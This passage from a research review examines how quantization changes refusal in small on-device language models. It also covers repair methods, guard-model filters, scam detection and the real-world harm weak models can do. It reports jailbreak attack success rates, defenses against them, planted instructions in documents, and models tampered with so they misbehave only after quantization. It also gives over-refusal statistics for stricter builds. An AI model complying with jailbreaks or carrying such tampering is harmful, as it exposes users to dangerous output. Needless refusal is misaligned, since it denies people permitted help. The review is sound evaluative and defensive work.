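The 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% compared with 9.5% before quantization. Combining the error rates on harmful and harmless requests gives a d′ of 1.4 both before and after quantization. Since d′ measures how well a model tells the two kinds of request apart, the 4-bit build was stricter but no better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate hardly changed on ordinary harmless requests that look harmful.

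The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. Kaya labeled 400 pairs of forced-start replies by hand without seeing which build had written them. These labels put the shift at 19.4 points, with a 95% range of 6 to 33. Most replies stopped at a limit of 128 tokens, often just as the model began to comply, and the judge missed many of those. Kaya was the only human labeler, and another person might have judged the cut-off replies differently. Still, the human labels, the judge and a separate guard model all show a shift in the same direction.

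### Artificial errors of the same size

Kaya added artificial errors to the 16-bit models to test whether safety training is so delicate that any disturbance to the weights shifts refusal in the same way. One version used the real rounding error with its sign reversed, three shuffled the real errors within each group, and three used random noise of the same overall size. Kaya also scaled the real error to half and to twice its size.

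| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real error, sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random errors, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors hardly shifted refusal, unlike the real ones, so the size of the error is not all that matters. The effect of the real error grew almost in proportion to its size and appeared to change direction when Kaya reversed the error's sign.

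A simple approximation accounts for this pattern. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the errors in individual weights, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be how strongly each weight affects compliance. For small errors,

change in compliance ≈ g₁e₁ + g₂e₂ + g₃e₃ + …

Reversing the sign of every rounding error reverses the sign of the sum, and doubling every error doubles the sum. Shuffling the errors among the weights keeps their sizes the same but makes most of the terms cancel. A build's effect therefore depends on which weights its method rounds up and which it rounds down.

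The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. In Llama, the six artificial errors produced shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, almost half of the real shift, so some of Llama's change may come from a general feature of rounding errors. The shifts from the reversed errors were also not statistically significant on their own, although each clearly differed from the real build's shift.

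### Why the number of bits is a poor guide

Kaya's comparison of formats points the same way. MXFP4 in the next table is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2 3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Plain 4-bit | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Build failed | −5.2 |
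| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

AWQ and plain rounding use the same number of bits, but only plain rounding shifted refusal in Llama. Q4_K_M didn't significantly shift it in either model. Its extra half bit isn't enough to explain this, because plain rounding in groups of 32 also takes 5 bits per weight, and it shifted refusal in Qwen by 4.1 points.

The usual quality check would not have reliably caught these shifts. Kaya measured quality by how much less probability each build assigned to the original model's harmless replies. MXFP4 scored worst in all three models but left Qwen's forced-start behavior unchanged. In Llama, half the real quantization error barely changed the quality measure but lowered compliance by 5.8 points. These results support Kadadekar's main argument that good quality is no evidence of intact refusal, and they don't rely on the doubtful baselines.

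These results come from three models from two companies. Each model always output its most likely next token, while chatbots usually pick with some randomness. Kaya fixed the main tests in advance but chose the free-start test for Llama after seeing a large shift on 200 other jailbreaks. The shift was smaller on the new jailbreaks (10.3 points against 14.5), as expected after such a choice, but still clear.

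### Why the audits disagree

The two studies conflict on Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ each lowered the model's refusal rate by more than 20 points. Kaya's AWQ build didn't change significantly, and the GPTQ build complied with fewer jailbreaks. The studies used different prompts, different software and separately made builds, so knowing the quantization method evidently doesn't help much in predicting how a particular file will behave.

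*Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) also found that no method was always safest. Kaya counts 66 builds in this audit, while the February 2025 version describes 24 evaluations based on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to 1,067 difficult questions, scored by a judge that agreed with human labels 92% of the time. QUIK, QUIP# and AQLM are three more rounding methods.

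| Build | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2-bit | 89.0 | 77.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. For Llama, AQLM at 2 bits was safer than QUIP# at 4 bits. These results fit the idea that safety depends on the particular errors each method introduces, though the researchers didn't test artificial errors.

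Wang and colleagues found that AWQ and GPTQ made Qwen2.5 models slightly more resistant to attack. AWQ did best, lowering the average attack success rate by 15.9%. (They don't say whether this is relative or in percentage points.) They suggest that compression filters out noise that jailbreaks exploit. Alternatively, the compressed models may have been worse at following complicated jailbreaks, since small models often resist jailbreaks by failing to understand them. An average over 12 attack types isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

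Other apparent changes are too small to interpret. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) compares six models, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters, at full precision and at 4 bits. The refusal rate stayed the same in three, rose by 10 percentage points in two and fell by 10 in one. Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests a very short list of prompts. With ten prompts, each of these changes would come from a single reply.

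Comparisons between a quantized model and its original can also change more than the rounding. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate of Llama 2 7B rose from 0.3% to 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ, but the two figures come from different sampling settings. With the settings that produced 42.4%, the 16-bit model already had a rate of 25.1%. An 8-bit build reached 39.1%, which is hard to attribute to rounding because 8-bit rounding errors are much smaller than 4-bit ones.

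Differences in prompts, software, scoring and individual rounding errors could therefore explain most of the disagreement among these results. The number of bits does matter when it is very low. In a separate test of AWQ by Chen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 17.4% of the time at 4 bits, 29.5% at 3 and 38.6% at 2. Heavy compression also damages the text. Human labelers in the audit by Kharinaev and colleagues found errors such as gibberish in 6.3% of a 2-bit Llama build's replies, compared with 0.7% for the original.

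### Repairing a build

Q-resafe, developed by Chen and colleagues, restores refusals after quantization. The original and quantized models answer the same prompts, and DPO then trains the quantized model to prefer the original's replies to its own, so nobody has to label the replies. To limit side effects, the method updates only the weights that matter most to these replies. It estimates a weight's importance by multiplying the weight's value by how strongly a small change in it would affect the reply's probability.

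In a 4-bit Llama 2 7B, Q-resafe cut the attack success rate from 42.2% to 1.8% by updating 60% of the weights. Updating all of them cut it to 1.6%. Ordinary DPO on the same kind of pairs worked about as well but took three to eight times as long. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the original model's replies, while choosing which weights to update mainly saves computing time. That helps with very small models, because full DPO on them takes little computation anyway.

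For AWQ, the researchers skipped DPO and kept the important weights at 16 bits. Attack success then returned to about the original level. If they again selected 60% of the weights, however, the build would average

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

which is more than an 8-bit build needs.

Wee and colleagues build safety into the quantization itself. Their method adjusts the weights before rounding so that the quantized model's token probabilities stay close to those of the chat model and move away from those of the base model, which had no safety training. It focuses on the 500 tokens where the chat and base models differ most and needs only 128 samples of ordinary text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this took 26 minutes, compared with 22 for a similar method without the safety goal.

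Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench with this method, compared with 57.5 with the best competing method and 62.6 for the original model. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions about safety, so these scores mostly measure knowledge rather than refusal. The researchers also rounded the model's activations to 4 bits, which does more damage than rounding the weights alone.

Pushing a model away from its base version could be the wrong fix for a build like Kaya's Llama, which had become too strict. Q-resafe is more flexible, because the original model's reply can be better than the quantized model's whether the quantized model refuses too little or too much. A developer would have to include harmless prompts to correct over-refusal. Neither study's main tests measure over-refusal.

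A repair can also reverse damage done before quantization. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ordinary instructions mixed with varying amounts of harmful data. They then used the rounding step to push the model's internal activity on harmful prompts away from its activity on harmless ones. The average rate of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy on a knowledge test fell by less than a point. These were 8-bit builds, so the result doesn't show that the method can repair damage from 4-bit rounding.

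### Testing a build against its original

There is no general rule for predicting which builds change, so a developer has to test the exact file that users will run. Tampering is another reason to test it. Kaya cites work by Egashira and colleagues on models that behave well until someone quantizes them.

The original model and the quantized build should receive the same prompts and run with the same software, chat template and sampling settings. The prompts should include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that look harmful. An 8-bit build is a useful control because it shows how many labels change when the weights barely change.

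Suppose that b replies change from safe to harmful and c change from harmful to safe, out of n. The shift is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

In Kaya's free-start test of Llama, 13 of 400 replies changed toward compliance and 54 changed away from it, a net drop in compliance of 10.3 percentage points. The standard error is 2 points, so the drop is about five standard errors from zero. If 15% of labels change, a tester needs about 460 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 5 points.

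Kadadekar offers a first check that takes less work. Builds that refused less often also tended to lose their standard refusal openings and use a wider range of wording. A score based on these changes flagged all ten dangerous builds and put 23 of the 45 compressed builds in a low-risk group. Kadadekar tuned the score on the same builds, so it may do worse on new ones.

Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, propose a check that could help explain why a quantized model stops refusing dangerous requests. They examine the model's internal activity just before it replies for signs that it has recognized the danger, and compare these signs at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A quantized model that still recognizes the danger but no longer refuses may need a different repair from one that has stopped recognizing it. The smallest model they examine has 1.7 billion parameters.

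### Below 1 billion parameters

None of these studies reports separately how quantization changes refusal in a model with fewer than 1 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5 series, which includes a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but their comparison averages over the series. Kaya ran only one test on that model, for a different fault, in which a model fails to end its reply and invents the user's next message. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B did this in 10.5% of replies to harmless prompts, while the 0.5-billion-parameter version never did. Kaya also cites a study by Park and colleagues in which safety failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models.

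Very small models may be more fragile. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* that rounding after training does more damage to models trained on more text for their size. Liquid AI's 230-million-parameter model was trained on an extreme amount of text for its size. The research measured general performance, so applying its finding to refusal is an inference.

A developer can reduce the damage by simulating the rounding during training, so that the model adapts to it. Wang and colleagues list this technique among those Google used for Gemma 3, including the 270-million-parameter version. Kaya did not test any models trained this way.

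Very small models also have less need for 4-bit quantization. At 8.5 bits per weight, Gemma 3 270M takes about 287 MB, 135 MB more than at 4.5 bits but far below the 2 GB that an app can use on a typical phone. None of Kaya's 8-bit builds shifted significantly after correction for the number of tests, and scores from Kadadekar's judge changed by at most 2.6 points at Q8_0. For a model this size, 8 bits is the safer choice unless the device is unusually short of memory.

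## Whether filters on the device can make up for a weak model

A developer who doesn't trust a very small model's refusals can add a guard model, which reads each request or each reply and labels it safe or unsafe. If the label is unsafe, the app shows a fixed message instead of the assistant's reply, so how often the assistant itself refuses matters much less.

### Why classifying may be easier than answering

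A filter makes one choice between two or three labels, whereas an assistant has to choose hundreds of tokens in a row, and a wrong opening can spoil the whole reply. The filter also needs little factual knowledge, and its developer can use all of the filter's capacity for this one task. After training, the developer can still change how likely harm must be before the filter blocks a request.

A disguised request gets past a filter if the assistant can understand it and the filter can't. A 600-million-parameter filter will probably understand most disguised requests that Gemma 3 270M can, but a 15-million-parameter filter probably won't understand most of those that a 4-billion-parameter assistant can. Filters should therefore work best for the smallest assistants, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

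### Guard models at 0.6 billion parameters

Few guard models are very small. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a version with about 1 billion parameters, while the smallest of Google's first ShieldGemma models and IBM's first Granite Guardian models had 2 billion. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard comes in versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million labeled examples. Some are pairs with similar wording, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the model doesn't learn to flag the word "make". The model labels each request safe, controversial or unsafe. Controversial requests count as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

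The team scored guard models by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged requests that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful requests that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, over seven English tests of requests. The team's averages use whichever mode did better on each test, which an app developer can't do, so the last column gives averages recalculated using strict mode throughout.

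| Guard model | Parameters | Better mode on each test | One mode throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 89.3 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | – | 87.0 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | – | 85.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | – | 79.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | – | 70.0 |

Increasing Qwen3Guard's size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds less than 2 points. With one fixed mode, the smallest version scores slightly below two 7-billion-parameter models but still beats Llama Guard 3 8B and ShieldGemma 27B. Part of its lead over Llama Guard and ShieldGemma may come from different definitions of harm.

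Two of the seven tests, HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, contain only harmful requests, so precision is always 100% and recall can be calculated as F1/(2 − F1). In strict mode, the 0.6-billion-parameter model caught about 97% of the requests in one test and 98% in the other.

Alibaba built this guard model on Qwen3-0.6B, which gave harmful answers to 25 of 70 direct requests when Wang and colleagues tested it as an assistant. The guard model was tested on different requests, so the comparison is rough. But a network of this size can evidently recognize most plainly worded harmful requests, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the assistant's failures.

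If the filter and the assistant make independent mistakes, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer is

assistant's attack success rate × share the filter misses = 35.7% × 2.6% ≈ 0.9%

The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a harmful request that is hard for one model to recognize may also be hard for the other. In the worst case, the assistant answers every harmful request the filter misses, and the rate is 2.6%.

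The model did much worse on ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, most of them harmless. Its F1 there was 65.1 in strict mode and 77.7 in loose mode.

### LiteLMGuard

Nakka and colleagues tried a far smaller filter. For each of 61 categories of harm, they asked GPT-4o to write 20 prompts that it could answer and 20 that it couldn't, for a total of 2,440. They then trained seven kinds of classifier to tell the two groups apart. A fine-tuned version of ELECTRA, a text model with 15 million parameters, did best, with 97.75% accuracy.

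The reported percentages fit a test of 488 prompts with 11 errors, 7 in one group and 4 in the other. Nakka and colleagues don't say whether they count harmful or harmless prompts as positive, so the filter wrongly blocked either 1.6% or 2.9% of the harmless prompts.

The test was also easy. A classifier that averages the meanings of the words in a prompt and ignores their order reached 94.7%, so word choice alone separates most of these prompts. That would not be true of a set full of questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

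The researchers also tested the filter on 170 harmful requests from two other collections, asked directly and through two kinds of jailbreak. It classified 94% of them correctly and removed at least 87% of the unsafe replies, on average, from seven assistants with 1.9 to 3.8 billion parameters. For one of the two jailbreaks, it caught every request. But all the requests were harmful, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A filter could also learn to recognize that jailbreak's unusual format and would then block harmless requests in the same format.

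ShieldGemma came first in this comparison, about 4 points ahead of LiteLMGuard. But in the Qwen team's tests, ShieldGemma 9B had an F1 of 60.6 on HarmBench, which means it caught only about 43% of the harmful requests. Different prompts and thresholds could explain why the two studies' results differ, so a developer can't choose a guard model by comparing scores from separate studies.

### Filters and other defenses against jailbreaks

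Wang and colleagues tested four defenses that act on the request, on all 59 of their small and very small models and against 11 attack types, including the direct request.

| Defense | Effect on attack success | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-1B labels the request | Cut to about half for most attack types | Only a 2% reduction for one type |
| A program blocks requests with stretches of improbable text | Cut to almost zero for some types | No real effect on jailbreaks in natural language |
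| A program splits the words into unusual pieces | Cut to about 20% for most types | The assistant also misreads harmless requests |
| The prompt includes a reminder to be safe | Reduced by at most 16% | Little effect on the weakest models |

A guard model that halves the attack success rate misses about half of the requests that would have succeeded, which is far worse than the Qwen3Guard results on plain requests. The disguises explain some of the difference, and Wang and colleagues think deceptive material in the most resistant jailbreak confuses the classifier. Their questions also include political lobbying and financial advice, which a guard model trained on a different list of harms may classify as acceptable.

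Splitting words differently works mainly by making requests harder for the model to understand. One 1.2-billion-parameter model read "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless, irrelevant reply. An assistant that misreads requests this way will also fail at ordinary tasks.

Safety reminders mainly helped the model families that were already safer, because a reminder can only prompt a model to use judgment it already has. In those families, attack success fell to between 54% and 86% of its original level. It barely changed in the weaker families and rose slightly in MobileLLaMA.

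The fifth defense, the further training described earlier, changes the assistant itself. It cut average attack success from 58% to 10% in three weak models (with about 0.5, 1.6 and 4 billion parameters) but hardly helped against the multi-turn jailbreak. The jailbreak used in training stopped working, and several similar ones almost never worked. Two that rephrase the request in ordinary language still succeeded about 20% of the time.

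The four defenses in the table weren't tested on the multi-turn jailbreak because they examine a single message. A guard model that reads the whole conversation might do better, but a phone would have to process more text at every turn.

### The cost in memory and delay

The table shows the memory needed to add a filter to Gemma 3 270M, whose 8-bit build takes about 287 MB. The estimates use 16 bits per weight for LiteLMGuard and 8.5 for the other two filters. The last column adds 20% for working memory.

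| Filter | Filter's weights | Both models' weights | With working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard (15 million) | 30 MB | 317 MB | 380 MB |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6 billion) | 638 MB | 925 MB | 1,110 MB |
| Llama Guard 3 (1 billion) | 1,063 MB | 1,350 MB | 1,620 MB |

All three combinations fit within the roughly 2 GB that an app can use on a phone with 8 GB of memory. But adding Qwen3Guard more than triples the memory needed for weights, which is a serious drawback for a developer who chose a tiny assistant so that it would run on cheap phones. The same memory could hold a single assistant with about 870 million parameters, and if that assistant refused well, it would also be more useful. Wang and colleagues suggest a "safety adapter", a small add-on trained separately by developers. An adapter that turned the assistant's own weights into a filter would avoid storing a second full model.

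LiteLMGuard averaged about 135 milliseconds per request across a OnePlus 12, a Pixel 8 and a Samsung S21, a delay most users would not notice. The slowest checks on the Pixel took almost half a second.

Guard models that generate text are slower because they read a written safety policy along with the request. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Igor Fedorov and colleagues at Meta, 2024) describes a compressed 440 MB guard model that takes up to 2.5 seconds to produce its first token on an ordinary Android phone, which can be longer than the assistant takes to write a short reply.

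Checking replies adds another delay. If the app waits for a complete reply of 100 tokens at 20 tokens a second, the user sees nothing for 5 seconds. One version of Qwen3Guard avoids this by labeling each token as the assistant writes it, so the app can stop the reply partway through. Checking replies has an advantage against jailbreaks because harmful instructions may be easy to recognize even when the request was disguised. But the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard that labels complete texts averaged an F1 of 82.0 on replies, 6 points lower than on requests.

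### How many alarms are false

Most people rarely ask for anything harmful, so even an accurate filter is usually wrong when it raises an alarm. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it flags

- 95 of the 100 harmful requests
- 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless requests

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms (4.5%) are correct. A user who makes 20 harmless requests a day would get a false alarm every two or three days. Catching every harmful request would raise the share of correct alarms only to 4.8%.

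This problem doesn't show up in published scores because most safety tests contain a far larger share of harmful requests than ordinary use does. The same filter would have an F1 of 96% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but only 9% if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. In the normal-distribution model used earlier for over-refusal, this filter has a d of 3.7. For half of its alarms to be right, it could wrongly flag only about 0.07% of harmless requests. At that threshold, it would catch only 69% of harmful ones.

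Developers can also run the filter only where harmful messages are more common. If 1 message in 20 is harmful, 71% of the original filter's alarms are correct. Showing a warning instead of refusing also helps, because a false warning that the user can dismiss disrupts the user far less than a mistaken refusal.

### Scam detection in Singapore

Scam detection uses both of these remedies. In October 2026, Google DeepMind and GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, announced a project to detect scams in private chats on Android phones. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) describes lightweight Gemma models that run on the phone and send no data to the cloud. "Lightweight" could mean anything from 270 million parameters to several billion, so the project is not yet evidence about very small models.

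The model has to run on the device because a server can't scan encrypted messages. Siew (2026) reports in *Google partners Singapore government for latest AI tools to fight scams* that the developers will train it on local data to recognize people who pose as Singapore's banks, public institutions and well-known figures. They plan to keep training it as scams change. When it detects a likely scam, it will show a warning on the screen.

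Detecting scams is a much narrower task than judging every request to a chatbot. Scammers often claim authority, press the victim to hurry and ask for a one-time password, and a small model can learn these patterns without much other knowledge.

The Thai news site Post Today (2026) reports that the system is 89% accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the test messages were scams. If 1 message in 1,000 were a scam, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate. At that same rate, a model that misclassified 11% of ordinary messages would raise about 110 false alarms for each scam.

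According to Post Today, however, an ordinary detector screens messages first, and the AI model examines only the risky ones. If the detector sent 10% of harmless messages to the model and the model wrongly flagged 11% of those, the combined false-alarm rate would be 1.1%. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because the model may be more likely to flag the harmless messages that the detector also mistakes for risky ones.

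Post Today also reports that the system has been available in Singapore since October 14, but Siew and CNA's *GovTech and Google DeepMind developing real-time detection of AI scams on devices* (2026) both described it that day as still in development.

Older scam filters also limit what they scan. ScamShield, an earlier Singapore app, checks only text messages from unknown senders, according to GovInsider's *Meet Singapore’s latest weapon against scams*. It therefore skips conversations with family and friends and checks only messages among which scams are more common. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a similar on-device filter in Google Messages that lets users dismiss its warnings.

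An on-device filter's mistakes are harder to find because it keeps messages private. WhatsApp's Scam Alert keeps message content on the phone, and Meta measures its performance only through anonymous totals (Meta, 2026). A developer can learn from such totals that users dismiss many warnings, but can't read the messages to find out why.

### When the owner can switch the filter off

Because the phone belongs to the user, someone who wants harmful answers can turn off an on-device filter or run the same open-weight assistant in an app without one. This is a serious weakness against determined users, but a much smaller one when the user wants the protection.

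A filter on the device can help protect people who have no reason to disable it, such as those who might fall for a scam or whose assistant reads emails and documents that may contain instructions planted by an attacker. Wang and colleagues recommend scanning local documents for such instructions. A separate filter can also protect someone who unknowingly downloads a sabotaged model, because the saboteur has changed the assistant's weights and not the filter's.

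The user in Nakka and colleagues' scenario, who stumbles on weak refusals and keeps asking, falls between these two. A filter built into the app may stop this person at the first attempt, while the intention is still weak. But someone who can download a model from a public website can probably also find an app without a filter. Tests on lists of harmful prompts can't measure how many people would give up rather than look for one.

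Children are a harder case because the parent wants the filter and the child may not. A bedtime story app therefore has to prevent the child from turning the filter off, which may depend on the phone's operating system. Someone in crisis who asks about self-harm may not want the filter either, but may not look for a way around it. A filter that shows that person a helpline number could be useful even though it would take only a minute to remove.

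## How much harm a very small model can do

A less capable model gives less help to someone making a chemical weapon, as the low-stakes view assumes, but it also gives worse medical advice. Scam messages and propaganda only need to be readable and on topic, so extra ability matters little once a model can write such text.

### Expert knowledge for serious attacks

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety organization, measured how hazardous knowledge changes with model size. They gave Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models a multiple-choice test called WMDP. Its questions are mostly harmless in themselves but cover subjects relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so a refusal couldn't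 lower the score.

The table shows the chemistry results. The last column estimates the share of questions that each model answers correctly without guessing. The formula is (score − 25%) / 75%, which assumes that the model picks at random on all other questions.

| Model | Parameters | Chemistry score | Share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 37% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 40% | 20% |
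| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 46% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 53% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 67% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 73% | 64% |

Llama 3.2 1B, the one very small model tested, does only a little better than chance. The gap between models would be wider in practice, because a serious attack depends on getting many things right. If a plan needed ten facts and a model got each one right as often as it does on this test, the largest model would get all ten right about 4% of the time, and Llama 3.2 1B about 0.01%.

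The test is a poor guide to practical skill, however. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 43.3% on the chemistry questions. Llama 3.2 3B scores higher, but it is surely not better at chemistry than the experts.

Dombrowski and colleagues also asked the models 1,111 open-ended questions about weapons and cyberattacks. With its original safety training intact, Qwen2.5-0.5B complied with 78% of the chemical questions, 74% of the biological ones and 73% of the hacking ones. Llama 3.2 1B complied with 2% to 3%. Wang and colleagues found that the same Qwen model gave harmful answers to only 13% of direct requests, so a low rate on everyday crimes may not extend to technical questions about weapons. The two studies used different judges, which could explain part of the difference.

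Dombrowski and colleagues estimate danger by multiplying the test score by the compliance rate. The result is 0.37 × 0.78 = 0.29 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 0.73 × 0.06 = 0.04 for the unmodified Llama 3.1 405B. The half-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be seven times as dangerous. The formula gives credit for lucky guesses and treats a willing but mostly wrong answer as partly dangerous. The researchers call it only a proxy and warn that it may overestimate the danger.

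The case that very small models pose little risk is strongest here, because an attacker who can download Qwen2.5-0.5B can also download a model with far more knowledge. Qwen2.5-0.5B's refusals would still have to improve a lot before anyone could trust it with such questions.

### What weak models write when they comply

A reply can count as a successful attack and still be of little use to the attacker. Wang and colleagues measured how often short sequences of words recurred in the replies their judge had labeled harmful. This repetition rate was above 0.4 in most of the model families with weak refusals, compared with below 0.05 in two larger models with 12 and 14 billion parameters. One version of TinyLlama 1.1B, asked how to hurt someone, kept repeating generic phrases about using a sharp object.

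Wang and colleagues conclude that small models' limited writing ability greatly reduces the practical harm of their jailbroken replies. This is good evidence against treating attack success rates as a direct measure of danger, but weaker evidence about the effect of model size. The most repetitive model, from the Dolly family, had 3 billion parameters and a repetition rate of 0.8, while the Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, wrote fluent and varied replies. They also turned off random sampling, which tends to make weak models repeat themselves more than they would in an ordinary app.

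### Bad advice

A very small model on a phone may hurt someone who asks about a fever or a wish to die, because a harmful answer takes no expertise to write. The usual safety tests mostly miss this harm because they look for failures to refuse harmful requests, not for errors such as a wrong dose of fever medicine in the answer to a legitimate one.

The best evidence comes from an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on an Android phone or tablet. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested the models behind it on 312 primary-care cases written by nurses in Kenya. A 120-billion-parameter judge model labeled each answer by whether following it could harm a patient. Without any reference documents to consult, the Gemma 4 models gave harmful answers at these rates:

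| Model size | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 2 billion (E2B) | 26% |
| 4 billion (E4B) | 16% |
| 26 to 33 billion | 6% to 9% |

The drop from 26% to 16% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. Compression isn't the cause either, since the E4B model's rate was 16.4% at 4 bits and 15.4% at 16 bits. The larger models were also more helpful. If the trend continues below 1 billion parameters, a very small model would do worse than any of these models, but nobody has run the test at that size.

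Two models of the same size can still differ greatly in how often they give dangerous answers. Ren compared Gemma 4 E4B with the older Gemma 3n E4B under three prompts, this time with passages from medical guidelines. The judge flagged 0, 1 and 0 of Gemma 4's answers as dangerous, and 4, 11 and 15 of Gemma 3n's. A second AI model reviewed the flags and classified Gemma 4's single case as ordinary first aid for choking, but about 21 of Gemma 3n's 30 as serious errors, including a syphilis dose about ten times too low. No clinician has checked these judgments.

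Gemma 3n was also the more helpful of the two, because it gave specific advice. With the basic prompt, Gemma 4 told the nurse to refer the patient to a doctor in a third of cases. A better prompt cut this to 3% and doubled the share of key facts in its answers, while potentially harmful answers rose only from 12.8% to 15.7%. So a developer can make a small medical assistant more useful without making it much more dangerous. But even the safer model makes too many errors for a user like a frightened parent, who probably wouldn't notice a wrong dose that a nurse might catch.

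For self-harm, the developer's choices may matter more than the model's size. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, gives Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B nearly equal scores on English self-harm prompts (2.52 and 2.56), well below their scores on harmless prompts (3.65 and 3.69). Large models that run on servers vary widely. In *Between Help and Harm* (2025), 1.9% of DeepSeek-V3.2's replies about self-harm were harmful, compared with 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's.

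Without the assistant, a person in distress might have a search engine, a friend or nothing at all. Ren's planned field test did not take place, so it isn't known whether the Zanzibar assistant would leave patients better or worse off than having no assistant.

### Errors in features that people already use

Apple's notification summaries are the clearest case of harm from a language model running on people's phones. Apple says on-device models write the summaries. Willison (2024) describes a summary that turned a BBC headline into the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. Another falsely reported the arrest of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. *Apple Intelligence notifications* (Lane, 2026) reports that Apple then withdrew the summaries for news apps.

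Nobody had asked for anything harmful, so refusal training would not have helped. The 3-billion-parameter model failed at a task that seems easy enough for a model of its size. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) later tested Apple's model on 900 ambiguous social situations. In 15% of them, its summary included a made-up association between a person and some trait or action, and 72% of those associations followed a stereotype. Gemma 3 1B, a third of the size, made up associations in only 6% of cases. Apple has since introduced a new generation of on-device models, so these figures may no longer apply to its phones.

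Rare errors add up when a feature is this common. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* puts the number of devices in the hundreds of millions. If 100 million people each received ten summaries a day and one summary in 10,000 was seriously misleading, there would be 100,000 seriously misleading summaries every day.

There is much less evidence about toys and companions. Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* (2026) rates the risk of three AI companion toys as unacceptable, but these toys connect to the internet, so their failures are not evidence about on-device models. *The Easy Way to Build Interactive AI Toys for Your Kids* describes how hobbyists can already build a toy that uses an offline model on a home computer. It warns that any language model can say something a parent won't like, but reports no safety tests.

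### Messages in bulk

A scammer or propagandist needs text that is good enough, in large amounts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, measured how good that is. They had 24 models write short political messages and showed them to Americans in an experiment with 25,982 participants. The open-weight models ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. On average, a message moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and the effect grew with size as follows:

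gain in persuasion ≈ 1.26 points × ln(larger size / smaller size)
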